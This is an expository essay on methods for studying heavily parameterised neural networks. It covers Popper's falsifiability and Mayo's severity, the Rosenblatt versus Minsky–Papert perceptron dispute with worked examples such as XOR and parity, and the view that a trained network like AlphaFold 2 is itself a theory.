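# How to study systems with many adjustable parameters: neural networks as theories, experiments or a new kind of object

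## Why many adjustable parameters are a problem for testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers automatically, changing them little by little until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. Nobody derives them from principles or measures them one at a time. Neural networks can predict the shapes of proteins, translate between languages and write computer programs, and scientists now both use them as tools and study them as objects.

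Large neural networks are awkward to study because the usual methods for testing a theory were developed for theories with only a few adjustable parameters, and a network may have billions. Physicists and statisticians have long distrusted a close fit that required many parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this distrust applies to networks and, just as importantly, about what a test of a network would test.

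### One unit, three parameters

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. A unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, computes

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Suppose that $x_1$ is the floor area of a flat in square metres, $x_2$ is its distance from the city centre in kilometres, and the output is an estimate of the monthly rent. With $w_1 = 12$, $w_2 = -20$ and $b = 300$, the estimate for a flat of 50 square metres, 4 kilometres from the centre, is 600 − 80 + 300 = 820. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are the unit's parameters. A parameter is a number inside a model that is set by fitting or training rather than chosen by hand. Practitioners call the $w$'s weights and $b$ the bias, and often call all of them "weights". In a full network, each unit applies a fixed function to its sum and passes the result to other units. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine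 Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines the whole network as a repeated composition of such small functions.

Training sets the parameters. It requires examples with known answers and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the outputs are from those answers. If the flat actually rents for 900, the estimate is 80 too low, and a loss equal to the square of the error is 6,400. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slopes are −8,000 for $w_1$, −640 for $w_2$ and −160 for $b$. With a step size of 0.0001, the parameters become 12.8, −19.936 and 300.016, the estimate rises to about 860, and the loss drops to about 1,580. Training a real network repeats this step many times, using many examples.

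The experimenter chose the step size before training. Settings chosen this way are called hyperparameters, and they include the number of units and the way the units connect.

Suppose the unit has only two flats to fit, the first one at its original estimate of 820 and another of 30 square metres, 2 kilometres out, at 620. The original setting (12, −20, 300) reproduces both rents exactly, and so does (10, 0, 320). The first setting takes 20 off the rent for every kilometre, while distance has no effect in the second. For a flat of 50 square metres 10 kilometres out, they therefore give rents of 700 and 820, and the two examples provide no reason to prefer either. Such a model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, often in many different ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the word to neural networks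 in general and contrasts them with the parsimonious models that classical learning theory handles well.

Real networks differ from the unit above mainly in size. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, has 93 million parameters according to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), or 97 million according to *ScaleFold* (2024), a paper on speeding up its training. Large language models have billions. By contrast, the Standard Model, the best theory in particle physics, has nineteen, according to *Models, Large Language and Otherwise*, a physicist's blog essay comparing the two kinds of model. That number varies slightly with what is counted. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) lists eighteen: six quark masses, three masses of charged leptons such as the electron, three strengths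 of forces, two numbers for the Higgs field, and four for the way quarks mix. A parameter for a possible extra term in the strong force makes nineteen, and *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) also includes neutrino parameters, for a total of 26.

Each of the Standard Model's nineteen parameters also has a name and a physical role. A physicist can measure the mass of a quark in one experiment and use that value in the next. An individual weight in AlphaFold 2 has no comparable role outside that network.

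### Fitting an elephant

The best-known statement of this problem is a joke by the mathematician John von Neumann, which the physicist Freeman Dyson (2004) reports hearing from Enrico Fermi. In the spring of 1953, Dyson visited Fermi in Chicago to show him graphs of how mesons scatter off protons. Dyson's students had calculated the curves from a then-current theory of the strong nuclear force, and the results agreed pretty well with Fermi's own measurements. Fermi said that a calculation needs either a clear physical picture or a self-consistent mathematical formalism, and that Dyson had neither. When Dyson asked whether the agreement with the data didn't impress him, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculation used. There were four, all from cut-off procedures the team had introduced to make the calculation work. Fermi replied that von Neumann used to say he could fit an elephant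 with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five.

In Dyson's account, the line about the number of parameters came last, after the complaints about physics and mathematics, though people usually quote it as if it were the whole objection. It took away his only remaining defence, that his curves agreed with the measurements, because four free numbers with no physical meaning could have produced that agreement whether or not the theory was right. The theory was wrong, even though it agreed decently with good data. Mesons consist of quarks, which nobody had yet proposed, and Dyson concluded fifty years later that no theory of the strong force could have been adequate without them.

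(Jürgen Mayer, Khaled Khairy and Jonathon Howard eventually drew the elephant, as the blog post *Getting elephants trunk to wiggle II* (2013) reports. They used four complex parameters, which is eight ordinary numbers, so von Neumann was boasting slightly.)

### Counting the observations that could refute a theory

Karl Popper had made the same worry precise almost twenty years before that meeting. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper (1959) argues that scientists should prefer the theories that they can test most severely. He compares how severely theories can be tested by their dimension, which is the number $d$ such that no $d$ observations can contradict the theory but some set of $d + 1$ can.

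His example is the path of a planet. A circle has three adjustable parameters, two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. Suppose an astronomer plots the planet at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Exactly one circle passes through these points, $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. This doesn't support the hypothesis that the orbit is circular, since some circle passes through almost any three points. The fourth observation is the first that could refute the hypothesis, and it would do so if the planet appeared at (0, −2), which is not on the circle.

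The hypothesis that the orbit is an ellipse survives this without trouble. An ellipse has five free numbers: two for the centre, two for the lengths of its axes and one for its tilt. Every ellipse through the four points has an equation of the form

$$2x^2 + Bxy + y^2 + y - 2 = 0$$

and $B$ can still take any value between about −2.8 and 2.8. A fifth observation, say at (1, −1), forces $B$ to be zero and leaves a single curve. Only with the sixth does the astronomer learn anything about whether the orbit is an ellipse. A position of (−1, −1) would lie on the curve, and one well away from it would sink the hypothesis. (The counts assume a favourable spread of points: as Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2005), in *Popper, Falsification and the VC-dimension*, point out, three positions in a straight line already rule out every ellipse.)

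Popper argued that the more free parameters a set of curves has, the harder it is to refute the theory the curves represent, because more observations are needed before one can conflict with it. He thought that Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, succeeded partly because he started with the circle, which was easy enough to refute that its failure was clear. Popper acknowledged that in 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had measured the simplicity of a law by its lack of free parameters, but he disagreed with them about why simplicity is valuable. They thought a simple law was more probable in advance, whereas Popper thought it was less probable because it rules out more, and he valued it for that reason.

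Popper also quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl's condition that a class of functions must have fewer parameters than there are observations to fit if its fit is to mean anything. Overparameterised networks routinely fail to meet this condition. AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, and Nielsen puts its basic training data at about 170,000 protein structures. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each structure records the positions of many atoms, but nobody designing such a network starts by checking that it meets Weyl's condition.

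AlphaFold 2 can still be tested despite its 93 million parameters, because Popper's dimension applies to a set of curves, such as all ellipses, rather than to a single curve. Training fixes the value of every parameter, so a trained network is like one particular ellipse, and a single new observation can contradict it. The parameter count does give reason to question how much the network's agreement with its training data shows.

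### Severe tests

In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) states the underlying idea without counting parameters. A claim has passed a severe test if it has passed a test that would probably have found it false, had it been false. That probability is the test's severity. Mayo (2024) also says in a lecture that we have no evidence for a claim when little or nothing has been done that would have exposed its flaws.

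By this definition, Dyson's graphs were a poor test because four arbitrary numbers made agreement likely whether or not the theory was right. The rent example has the same problem. Someone who trained the unit on two flats and got the first setting might conclude that distance from the centre lowers rents. The perfect fit would be no evidence for this, because a setting in which distance has no effect fits equally well.

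How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested, so the same network can pass a severe test of one claim and have no such support for another. Machine-learning researchers normally keep back a test set of examples not used in training. Suppose the claim is that the unit estimates the rents of flats in this city to within 50. Checking it against a few hundred new flats would very probably reveal the error if the claim were false, but the same flats might do little to test a claim about why rents differ. Stein and Raidl report that, in practice, when a network does badly on the test set, researchers normally adjust the hyperparameters and train again. Each time they repeat this with the same examples, a good result becomes a little easier to get by luck, which makes the test a little less severe.

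### The network, the recipe and the target

People who ask whether a neural network is a theory may have any of several objects in mind, and calling it a "model" doesn't make clear which one they mean. Stein and Raidl avoid the word for the function that training produces, because scientists already use "model" for something that represents a system in the world.

A trained network is an architecture (the units and their connections) with a value set for every parameter. The training recipe that produced it consists of the architecture, the data, the objective that the loss measures, the rule for updating the parameters, and the hyperparameters. A training run is one execution of a recipe and yields one trained network. Most recipes include random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines them. Running the same recipe with another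 seed produces different parameter values. The target is the part of the world that the network is meant to represent.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts the code that defines a network with the weights it has after training. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students readily understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them all, no one Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. This contrast makes the recipe look somewhat simpler than it is, because the recipe also includes the training data, which do not fit into a hundred lines. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the question of whether an account of vision must then include all of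 ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers trained many such networks. Lillicrap and Kording accept the point and attribute it to what the network has to learn. Most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which is full of facts that do not follow from anything simpler, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them.

With AlphaFold 2 the question whether it is a theory gets a different answer for each object:

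- **The trained network** is 93 million numbers, and Nielsen denies that it is a theory or explanation in the conventional sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason that would apply to many networks: one may map observations straight to predictions without representing any explicit theory of what lies between. Still, AlphaFold 2 assigns positions to the atoms of a protein, and an experiment can show those positions to be wrong. In that respect it does behave like a theory.
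- **The training recipe** is a set of instructions, and instructions are neither true nor false. Claims about the recipe are another matter. One could claim that far fewer known structures would have been enough, and the way to find out is to train again with less data, as the makers of OpenFold, an open near-copy of AlphaFold, did.
- **The target** is proteins, which are not a theory of anything. They fold through physical forces, and *Models, Large Language and Otherwise* makes the obvious but easily forgotten point that no neural network is involved when they do. A complete account of how AlphaFold 2 computes its answers might therefore say little about how a protein gets its shape.

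Four views of how to study such systems have different starting points. Some researchers see a trained network as a theory of its target, written in a notation that people cannot read, and think scientists should test its predictions. Others treat the trained network as an experimental system and intervene on it under controlled conditions to find out how it works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* defends the view that training itself can have a theory, much as physics has theories of mechanics, in which a few measurable quantities stand in for the many parameters. Still others hold that large networks are a new kind of scientific object, and that neither the methods made for theories nor those made for experiments are adequate without changes.

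## The perceptron dispute: Rosenblatt's experiments and Minsky and Papert's theorems

Researchers were already arguing about how to study neural networks when a network of fifty units was worth an experiment. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, began work on networks he called perceptrons. He generated many of them with partly random wiring, trained them, and looked for laws that held across the whole class. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead picked a task, such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece, and proved what any perceptron would need in order to do it. Much of the dispute was about method, though people mostly remember it as the story of a book that ended a field of research.

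Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blames some of the hostility to his work on the newspapers, which in 1958 had written about the perceptron in terms of Frankenstein's monster and a robot that thinks. He wanted to explain natural intelligence, and he calls a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". It irritated him when people capitalized the word and asked how Perceptron was doing, as if it were one machine, and he was tempted to ask them in return about Neutron and Electron.

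The simplest perceptron has three sets of units. The sensory units form a grid, called the retina, and each is either on or off. Fixed, random connections lead from the retina to the association units. Each association unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Every association unit then feeds a single response unit through an adjustable weight, and the response is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum. Training changes only these weights.

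### One design or a class of designs

Before Rosenblatt, most theorists who modelled the brain as a network used what he calls the monotypic approach. They specified a function, such as recognising a shape whatever its size and position, and designed a network of neuron-like switches to compute it. They then compared the finished design with a brain, hoping to find a resemblance. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such switches can compute any function definable in a finite number of unambiguous words.

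Rosenblatt proposed a genotypic approach, in which the theorist starts with rules, stated as constraints and probabilities, that generate a whole class of networks. The rules might set the number of units and the number of connections to each, with the origins of the connections chosen at random. Analysis and experiment then show what the networks in the class have in common. The theorist learns what function the networks perform at the end of the work, whereas a monotypic theorist has to specify the function at the beginning.

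Rosenblatt had five complaints about the older approach. First, it needed a full description of how an organism responds to each stimulus, and nobody had one for any species. Second, its designs often called for more neurons than a brain contains, wired so precisely that one wrong connection could stop the whole system from working. Third, it yielded no general laws, because a huge variety of wiring diagrams would perform the same function equally well, and the detail in a diagram hid what was essential. Fourth, studying a finished design could reveal little beyond the function the designer had started with. Fifth, no anatomist could trace the connections in nervous tissue finely enough to check a diagram against a brain.

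The third and fourth complaints do not depend on biology. If a designer builds a network to compute a function, its success tests nothing, because the design could hardly have failed. Fermi's complaint about Dyson's four arbitrary parameters was similar in that respect. And if a thousand other designs would compute the same function, success gives no reason to think that the brain uses this one.

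Rosenblatt quotes at length an objection to the genotypic approach by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland. Sutherland was criticising Donald Hebb, who had suggested that neurons that are often active together link up into working groups. On Hebb's theory, chance differences in wiring lead different people to recognise the same triangle using quite different circuits. Sutherland concluded that, if so, nobody could ever predict behaviour in detail from a detailed model of the underlying system, and that Hebb had unintentionally shown neurophysiological explanation to be impossible.

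Rosenblatt answers by pointing to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from the random motion of its molecules. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is, so a system can behave lawfully even when its parts are specified only statistically.

The answer addresses Sutherland's conclusion but not his premise. A statistical theory can predict how fast networks of a certain class will learn on average, but not which circuit a given individual uses for triangles. The gas is also a favourable comparison, because it has so many molecules that their differences cancel. Whether differences in wiring cancel has to be established separately for each property of interest. Rosenblatt concedes part of the point. Experiments had found surprisingly exact connections in some nervous systems, and he concludes that brains must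 mix specified and random wiring in proportions that nobody yet knew.

### The closed experimental system

Rosenblatt made it a rule to study a perceptron only as part of a closed experimental system, together with a defined set of stimuli and a control mechanism (a person or a device) that changes the weights by fixed rules. Apart from the random choices, this system is close to what the first section called a training recipe.

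A very small perceptron, with three association units, shows why he insisted on it. A picture of a cross switches on units 1 and 2, and a picture of a ring switches on units 2 and 3. The response should be +1 to the cross and −1 to the ring. All three weights start at zero.

Rosenblatt's error-correction rule changes the weights only after a wrong response, when it moves the weight of every active unit one step in the direction of the required response. The cross is shown first. Its sum is 0, which counts as wrong, so the weights of units 1 and 2 go up by one, giving weights of (1, 1, 0). The ring then gives 1 + 0 = 1, which is wrong because it is positive, so the weights of units 2 and 3 go down by one, giving (1, 0, −1). The cross now gives 1 and the ring −1. Both are correct, so the weights never change again.

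The same perceptron can fail at this task if the trainer moves the weights towards the required response after every picture, whether or not the perceptron's answer was right, and the cross appears ten times as often as the ring. After ten crosses and one ring, the weights are (10, 9, −1). The ring's sum is 8, so the perceptron calls it a cross, and more training in the same proportions makes the error larger. The network, the pictures and the correct answers haven't changed, so whether "this perceptron can learn to tell crosses from rings" is true depends on the training procedure. Rosenblatt proves more generally that training without error correction may never reach a solution and may lose one it had reached.

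### The convergence theorem

For error correction he proves something much stronger. Suppose that some setting of the weights would classify every stimulus correctly. Then the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights and whatever the order of the stimuli, provided that each one keeps coming back. If the weights start at zero and move in unit steps, the number of corrections $N$ satisfies

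$$N \le \frac{nM}{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of stimuli and $M$ is the largest number of association units that any one stimulus switches on. The quantity $\alpha$ measures how well the network's wiring keeps the two classes apart. To calculate it, write each stimulus as a list of which units it activates, and reverse the signs for the negative class. The cross becomes (1, 1, 0) and the ring (0, −1, −1). Mix the lists in any non-negative amounts whose squares add up to 1, and $\alpha$ is the smallest squared length that a mixture can have. Here it is 1, so the bound is 2 × 2 / 1 = 4 corrections. Training took two.

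The proof treats the weights as an arrow and bounds its squared length in two ways. A correction happens only when the current weights point the wrong way for a stimulus, so each correction adds at most $M$ to the squared length, and after $N$ corrections the squared length is at most $NM$. The weights are also the sum of the lists, each counted as many times as its stimulus was corrected, so the squared length is at least $\alpha N^2/n$. The lower bound grows with $N^2$ and the upper bound only with $N$, so they cannot both hold once $N$ is large enough. Corrections must therefore stop, which happens only when no errors remain.

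The theorem assumes that a solution exists. Rosenblatt shows that for every classification of on-off pictures there is some perceptron with a solution, but his proof uses one association unit for each possible picture. A retina of 20 by 20 points would therefore need $2^{400}$ units, a number with 121 digits, and he calls the construction uneconomical and of little practical interest. For a perceptron of fixed size, some classifications have no solution once there are more stimuli than association units, and the chance that a randomly chosen classification has one falls towards zero as the number of stimuli grows. He also warns that the bound is usually a poor estimate of how long training takes, and he puts theoretical learning curves for error correction first on his list of unsolved problems.

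### What the experiments found

When Rosenblatt's group could not work out a perceptron's behavior mathematically, they simulated it on a digital computer or built the machine. Their machine, the Mark I, adjusted its weights with motor-driven potentiometers, which are variable resistors like the volume knob on a radio. An operator set its connections on a large patch panel. Rosenblatt considered both the potentiometers and the patch panel intolerable for a much larger machine.

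A series of simulations by Carl Kesler illustrates the genotypic method. Kesler tested whether training the connections between the retina and the association units, as well as the final weights, helps perceptrons learn to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. He generated 20 perceptrons, each with 50 association units and 10 connections to each unit. He ran the same 20 through the same training sequences under each version of the rule, so chance differences in wiring could not explain a difference in the average learning curve. Changing the inner connections too readily slowed learning, because they shifted while the final weights were still adapting to the old arrangement.

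Another comparison used perceptrons with only 20 association units for 40 stimuli, often too few for a solution to exist with fixed wiring. When the wiring was random and fixed, networks whose units had 50 connections did worse than those whose units had 4, but they overtook them when training could alter the connections. Rosenblatt's explanation was that training can reduce a unit's useless connections to zero and keep the helpful ones, which makes little difference when a unit has only four. He had no quantitative theory of these networks, and his evidence consisted of averages over ten perceptrons on a single task.

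Rosenblatt called the rule that Kesler used a "back-propagating error correction procedure", though it only loosely resembles modern backpropagation. If the response unit was still wrong after its own weights had been corrected, the procedure picked association units at random, with set probabilities, and sent them signals to switch on or off. Rosenblatt made this step random because a deterministic rule that uses only local information can fail. He gives the example of a network with two units of each kind, in which all the weights start equal. Both association units always receive the same signals, so such a rule changes them identically, and they can never take on the two different roles that the task requires. Modern networks avoid the same problem by starting with random weights.

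Rosenblatt lists several deficiencies of the three-layer perceptron. It may need to be excessively large and take excessively long to train. It depends too heavily on a trainer who already knows the answers. It generalises badly, so a perceptron that has learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of its retina has learned nothing about telling them apart in the lower half. It also cannot separate a complex scene into parts, and he attributes the size problem to this last deficiency. For example, a perceptron that had to add a million digits at once would have to represent each of the $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences, whereas a system that took the digits one by one and kept a running total would need only about $10^8$ states.

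Rosenblatt expected that adding layers and connecting the association units to one another would correct most of these faults. He did not know how to correct the last one, and he said the most baffling obstacles he faced were separating figures from their background and recognizing relations.

### Starting from the task

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert write that most of this literature is without scientific value. By their count, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, which usually worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly as the problems got harder. Minsky and Papert set out to develop a theory rather than propose better experiments. They wanted to know which tasks are hard for a machine that weighs many small pieces of evidence at once, and they chose the perceptron because it was the simplest such machine that could still do something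 interesting.

In their version, a perceptron combines partial predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the picture. Each question $\varphi$ has the value 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the perceptron answers yes to the overall question if

$$\sum_{\varphi} a_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta$$

where $X$ is the picture, the $a_\varphi$ are the weights and $\theta$ is a threshold. With no restriction on the partial predicates there would be nothing to prove, since one of them could simply be the answer. Minsky and Papert therefore restrict how much of the picture each may depend on. A perceptron has order at most $k$ if none of its partial predicates depends on more than $k$ points, and the order of a task is the smallest $k$ for which some perceptron can perform it.

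Some tasks that look hard have low order. A figure is convex unless three points lie in a line with the outer two in the figure and the middle one outside it. A perceptron can check every three points in a line separately and reject the figure if any have this pattern, so convexity has order at most 3 on a retina of any size.

The best-known hard case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 0 when both inputs are off, so $b$ cannot be positive. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so $w_1 + b$ and $w_2 + b$ are both positive, and so is their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. The unit's sum when both inputs are on, $w_1 + w_2 + b$, is at least as large because $b$ is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0. No choice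 of weights, and therefore no amount of training, can make the unit compute XOR. XOR has order 2 because adding one partial predicate that depends on both inputs is enough to compute it: $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

Rosenblatt's perceptrons had association units, so this example did not refute them, although it is often said to have done so. In 1962 he had already left readers to verify that a network without these units cannot handle every classification. Minsky and Papert added an account of how the required resources grow.

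### Parity, connectedness and the size of the weights

Parity extends XOR to any number of points: the output is yes if an odd number of them are on. Its order is the number of points on the whole retina. Yuxi Liu, who writes about the history of neural networks, explains the proof in *reading perceptron book*. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are on, so if some perceptron computes parity, averaging its weights over all possible shuffles gives another that also does. In the averaged version, the weighted sum depends only on $t$, the number of points that are on. If no partial predicate depends on more than $k$ points, the sum is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. It has to be on one side of the threshold for $t = 0$ and switch sides each time $t$ increases by one, up to the full number of points. A polynomial can switch sides only as many times as its degree, so on a retina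 of 100 points, at least one partial predicate must depend on all 100.

This bears on Kesler's simulations. Perceptrons in which each association unit has 10 connections have order 10 at most, so none of them can compute the parity of 11 points, however many units it has and however long it trains. One can know this without running any of them.

The weights grow too. For three points the formula is

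$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + 4x_1x_2x_3$$

and each further point doubles the largest weight. If the sum is to differ by at least 1 between odd and even, then in the averaged version the weight on the predicate that covers all the points is at least $2^{19}$, or 524,288, for 20 points and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 100. No potentiometer can be set to one part in half a million, let alone the second figure. Minsky and Papert found tasks for which storing the weights would take more memory than storing a complete list of the figures to be recognised, which makes it hard to maintain that the machine has abstracted anything.

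Parity is an artificial task, so Minsky and Papert's results on connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, were more persuasive. Suppose each partial predicate depends on only a small patch of the retina, and take a figure made of three long horizontal bars. At the left end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and a second stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go to the bottom bar, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, the whole figure is connected.

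When both strokes are at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the weighted sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving either stroke down by itself connects the figure, so each move must raise the sum above the threshold. No patch is big enough to include both ends, so moving both strokes raises the sum by the two separate increases added together. The sum is then above the threshold, and the perceptron classifies the figure as connected even though it is in two pieces. This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

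A harder proof covers partial predicates whose points may lie anywhere, and shows that the order of connectedness still grows without limit as the retina grows. Minsky and Papert report that on a grid of 100 by 100 points that wraps round at the edges, each partial predicate would need to depend on many hundreds of points. A step-by-step procedure avoids this problem. Liu explains that Minsky and Papert designed a simple robot that walks about the grid and determines whether a figure is connected while remembering only two positions, however large the grid is. Rosenblatt had drawn the same contrast with his million digits, but as an illustration, not a theorem.

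Minsky and Papert apply the same standard to the convergence theorem. A machine with a finite number of possible settings could find a correct one by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success is worth little by itself. We also need to know how much faster the learning rule is than blind search, and for some geometric tasks the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. This is consistent with Rosenblatt's theorem, because his bound is inversely proportional to $\alpha$ and the theorem allows $\alpha$ to be tiny.

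### More layers

The limits on order apply only when each partial predicate depends on a limited number of points. The introduction to *Perceptrons* also defines a family without that restriction, the Gamba perceptrons. Each of their partial predicates computes a weighted sum over the whole retina and applies a threshold to it. Today this would be called a network with one hidden layer, a layer between input and output whose weights can also be chosen.

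Such a network can compute parity easily. For 100 points, it can use 100 hidden units, where the first switches on if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The network adds their outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. If 37 points are on, the first 37 hidden units are on and the total is 1; if 38 points are on, the total is 0. Every weight in the network has size 1. The theorem that parity needs a partial predicate covering the whole retina remains true, but the enormous weights are no longer needed because each predicate now does some of the counting.

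Training may not find the right weights even if they exist. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem covers only the last layer. He proved that his procedure for the inner layer would eventually reach a solution if one existed and the final weights were bounded, but he gave no useful estimate of how long that might take. In 1969 Minsky and Papert thought a general-purpose perceptron had little chance of doing well on a high-order task unless someone had chosen its partial predicates with that task in mind. They did expect learning by adjusting weights to work where the predicates suited the task, and they cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

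### Papert in 1988

By the mid-1980s, researchers in a new movement called connectionism were training networks with hidden layers. Its central text, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), describes a small network that learned XOR. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert retells the history as the tale of Snow White, casting himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill neural networks by a jealous sister, programmed artificial intelligence. He admits that *Perceptrons* was driven partly by some hostility but denies that its purpose was to kill neural networks. He says that more than half of the book consists of favourable findings about what perceptrons can do, and that he and Minsky asked what networks are good for, while others asked whether they are good.

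The XOR network needed 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. Papert wanted to know why this task should take that many and which others would take more. He thought enthusiasts who stressed that the network had learned something no single unit can, and sceptics who stressed how slowly it had learned, both missed this more interesting question. XOR combines two tasks, saying yes to one-zero and saying yes to zero-one, and each is much easier to learn alone. *Perceptrons* contains a similar theorem about a retina divided into three equal regions. Whether the first region has more points on than the third is a question of order 1, and so is whether the second has more than the third. But the order of the combined question, whether both are true, grows without limit as the retina grows. Papert worried that in networks which store everything everywhere, combining easy tasks might generally produce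 much harder ones.

Papert and Minsky had just added a new chapter to a reissue of their book. Papert summarises its complaint that the revived connectionist theories might rest on quicksand, because all the evidence came from toy-sized problems and no analysis showed that performance would hold up at realistic sizes. In the 1969 introduction, they had made much the same argument about the earlier experiments, saying that no good could come of experiments that ignored limits which appear only when a small model is made larger.

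### Two explanations of the decline

After 1969 many people took the book as proof that neural networks had no future, though its theorems cover a narrower class of networks. The sociological explanation is institutional. Symbolic artificial intelligence, which works with explicit rules and programs, was then establishing itself, with its own funding and authorities, and the verdict against networks helped legitimize it. Researchers could have interpreted the proofs in several ways, and the interpretation that prevailed was the one that favoured symbolic artificial intelligence. Papert partly agrees. He writes that money was at stake, and that a study of particular tasks was almost bound to become a general condemnation in a research culture used to judging whole mechanisms.

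In *The Perceptron Controversy*, Liu argues that networks declined in the 1960s because nobody could usefully make them bigger, and returned in the 1980s when backpropagation, an efficient way to compute how the loss changes with every weight in every layer, allowed them to grow. Liu attributes an "anti-scaling hypothesis" to Minsky and Papert, and considers it dead. In a passage that Liu (2024) reprints in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Minsky recalled that he had once naively hoped a big enough network might get lucky and learn to imagine things. According to Liu, Minsky gave up on networks after the 1950s because he could not afford a few million neurons.

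Papert rejected the technical explanation in advance. He pointed out that the networks that had made connectionism famous were small enough to run easily on the computers of 1970, and he attributed the revival to cultural fashion. He was right about the networks' size, but this shows only that hardware didn't prevent anyone from training a toy network in 1970. Such a network might still have persuaded nobody, and Papert himself was not persuaded by the ones he saw in 1988.

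The two explanations can both be true, since one concerns how people read the theorems and the other why no one answered them with a working machine. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, recalls that neural network research died a second time after the revival of the 1980s and came back two decades later as deep learning. This gives some support to Liu, because two declines probably need a more general explanation than one book from 1969.

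### What later networks settled

Multilayer networks showed that training can find useful partial predicates that nobody chose for the task, even in networks with many millions of weights, such as AlphaFold 2. The warning that networks would fail once they grew beyond toy problems was wrong as a general forecast. The theorems are still true, but they describe networks with restricted predicates, which few people now build.

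The dispute about method is less settled. Anyone who trains networks by the same recipe with several random seeds and reports the average is studying a sample from a class, as Rosenblatt did, so Sutherland's question about the individual network applies to that work too. Minsky and Papert wanted to know, before building anything, which tasks would require large resources from a given kind of network, and success at one task does not show whether the next will. Their theory of order fully explains why a single unit fails at XOR after any number of repetitions, but it gives no way to calculate the 2,232 repetitions that the network with a hidden layer needed.

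## The view that a trained network is a theory of its subject

Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert treated a network as something that needed a theory. Other researchers regard a trained network as itself a theory of its subject, such as proteins or a language, and see no reason why a good theory has to be readable.

*Billion-Parameter Theories* (Linehan, 2026) makes the argument for complex subjects in general. The famous laws of physics, such as $F = ma$, are very short, and Linehan thinks people wrongly came to expect short laws everywhere. The English past tense is a small example of a subject that a short law doesn't fully cover. Adding "-ed" works for most verbs but doesn't give "went" or "brought", so a complete theory has to include a list. Linehan expects the theory of a particular economy or climate always to be vast, though the architecture that can learn it might be compact. He counts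 a large language model as a theory of human language use because it is far smaller than what it represents and people can use it to predict and to ask what would happen if things were different.

Compression can be measured exactly. A word that a model predicts with a probability of one half can be stored in one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, points out that the parameters that make a text most probable therefore also give it the shortest description. But the parameters take up space too, and a big enough network could memorise its data. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, report that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per parameter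 and roughly four per token, that is 140 gigabytes of model for about 8,000 gigabytes of text. The model is too small to hold most of the text word for word, so much of what it stores must help to predict many different sentences. This comparison doesn't show how much of that is grammar and how much is facts about the world.

### AlphaFold 2 and the blind test

AlphaFold 2 is the best example of a network whose precise predictions could easily have been wrong. For each amino acid in a protein sequence, it predicts a position and estimates how accurate that prediction is.

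The system also searches databases for similar sequences, many of which are versions of the same protein in other species. Suppose a change in the 12th amino acid usually goes with a change in the 87th across hundreds of species. The two are far apart in the chain but probably close together in the folded protein, where a change in one could spoil the fit unless the other changed too. As Nielsen explains, AlphaFold 2 can learn from such correlations as well as from known structures.

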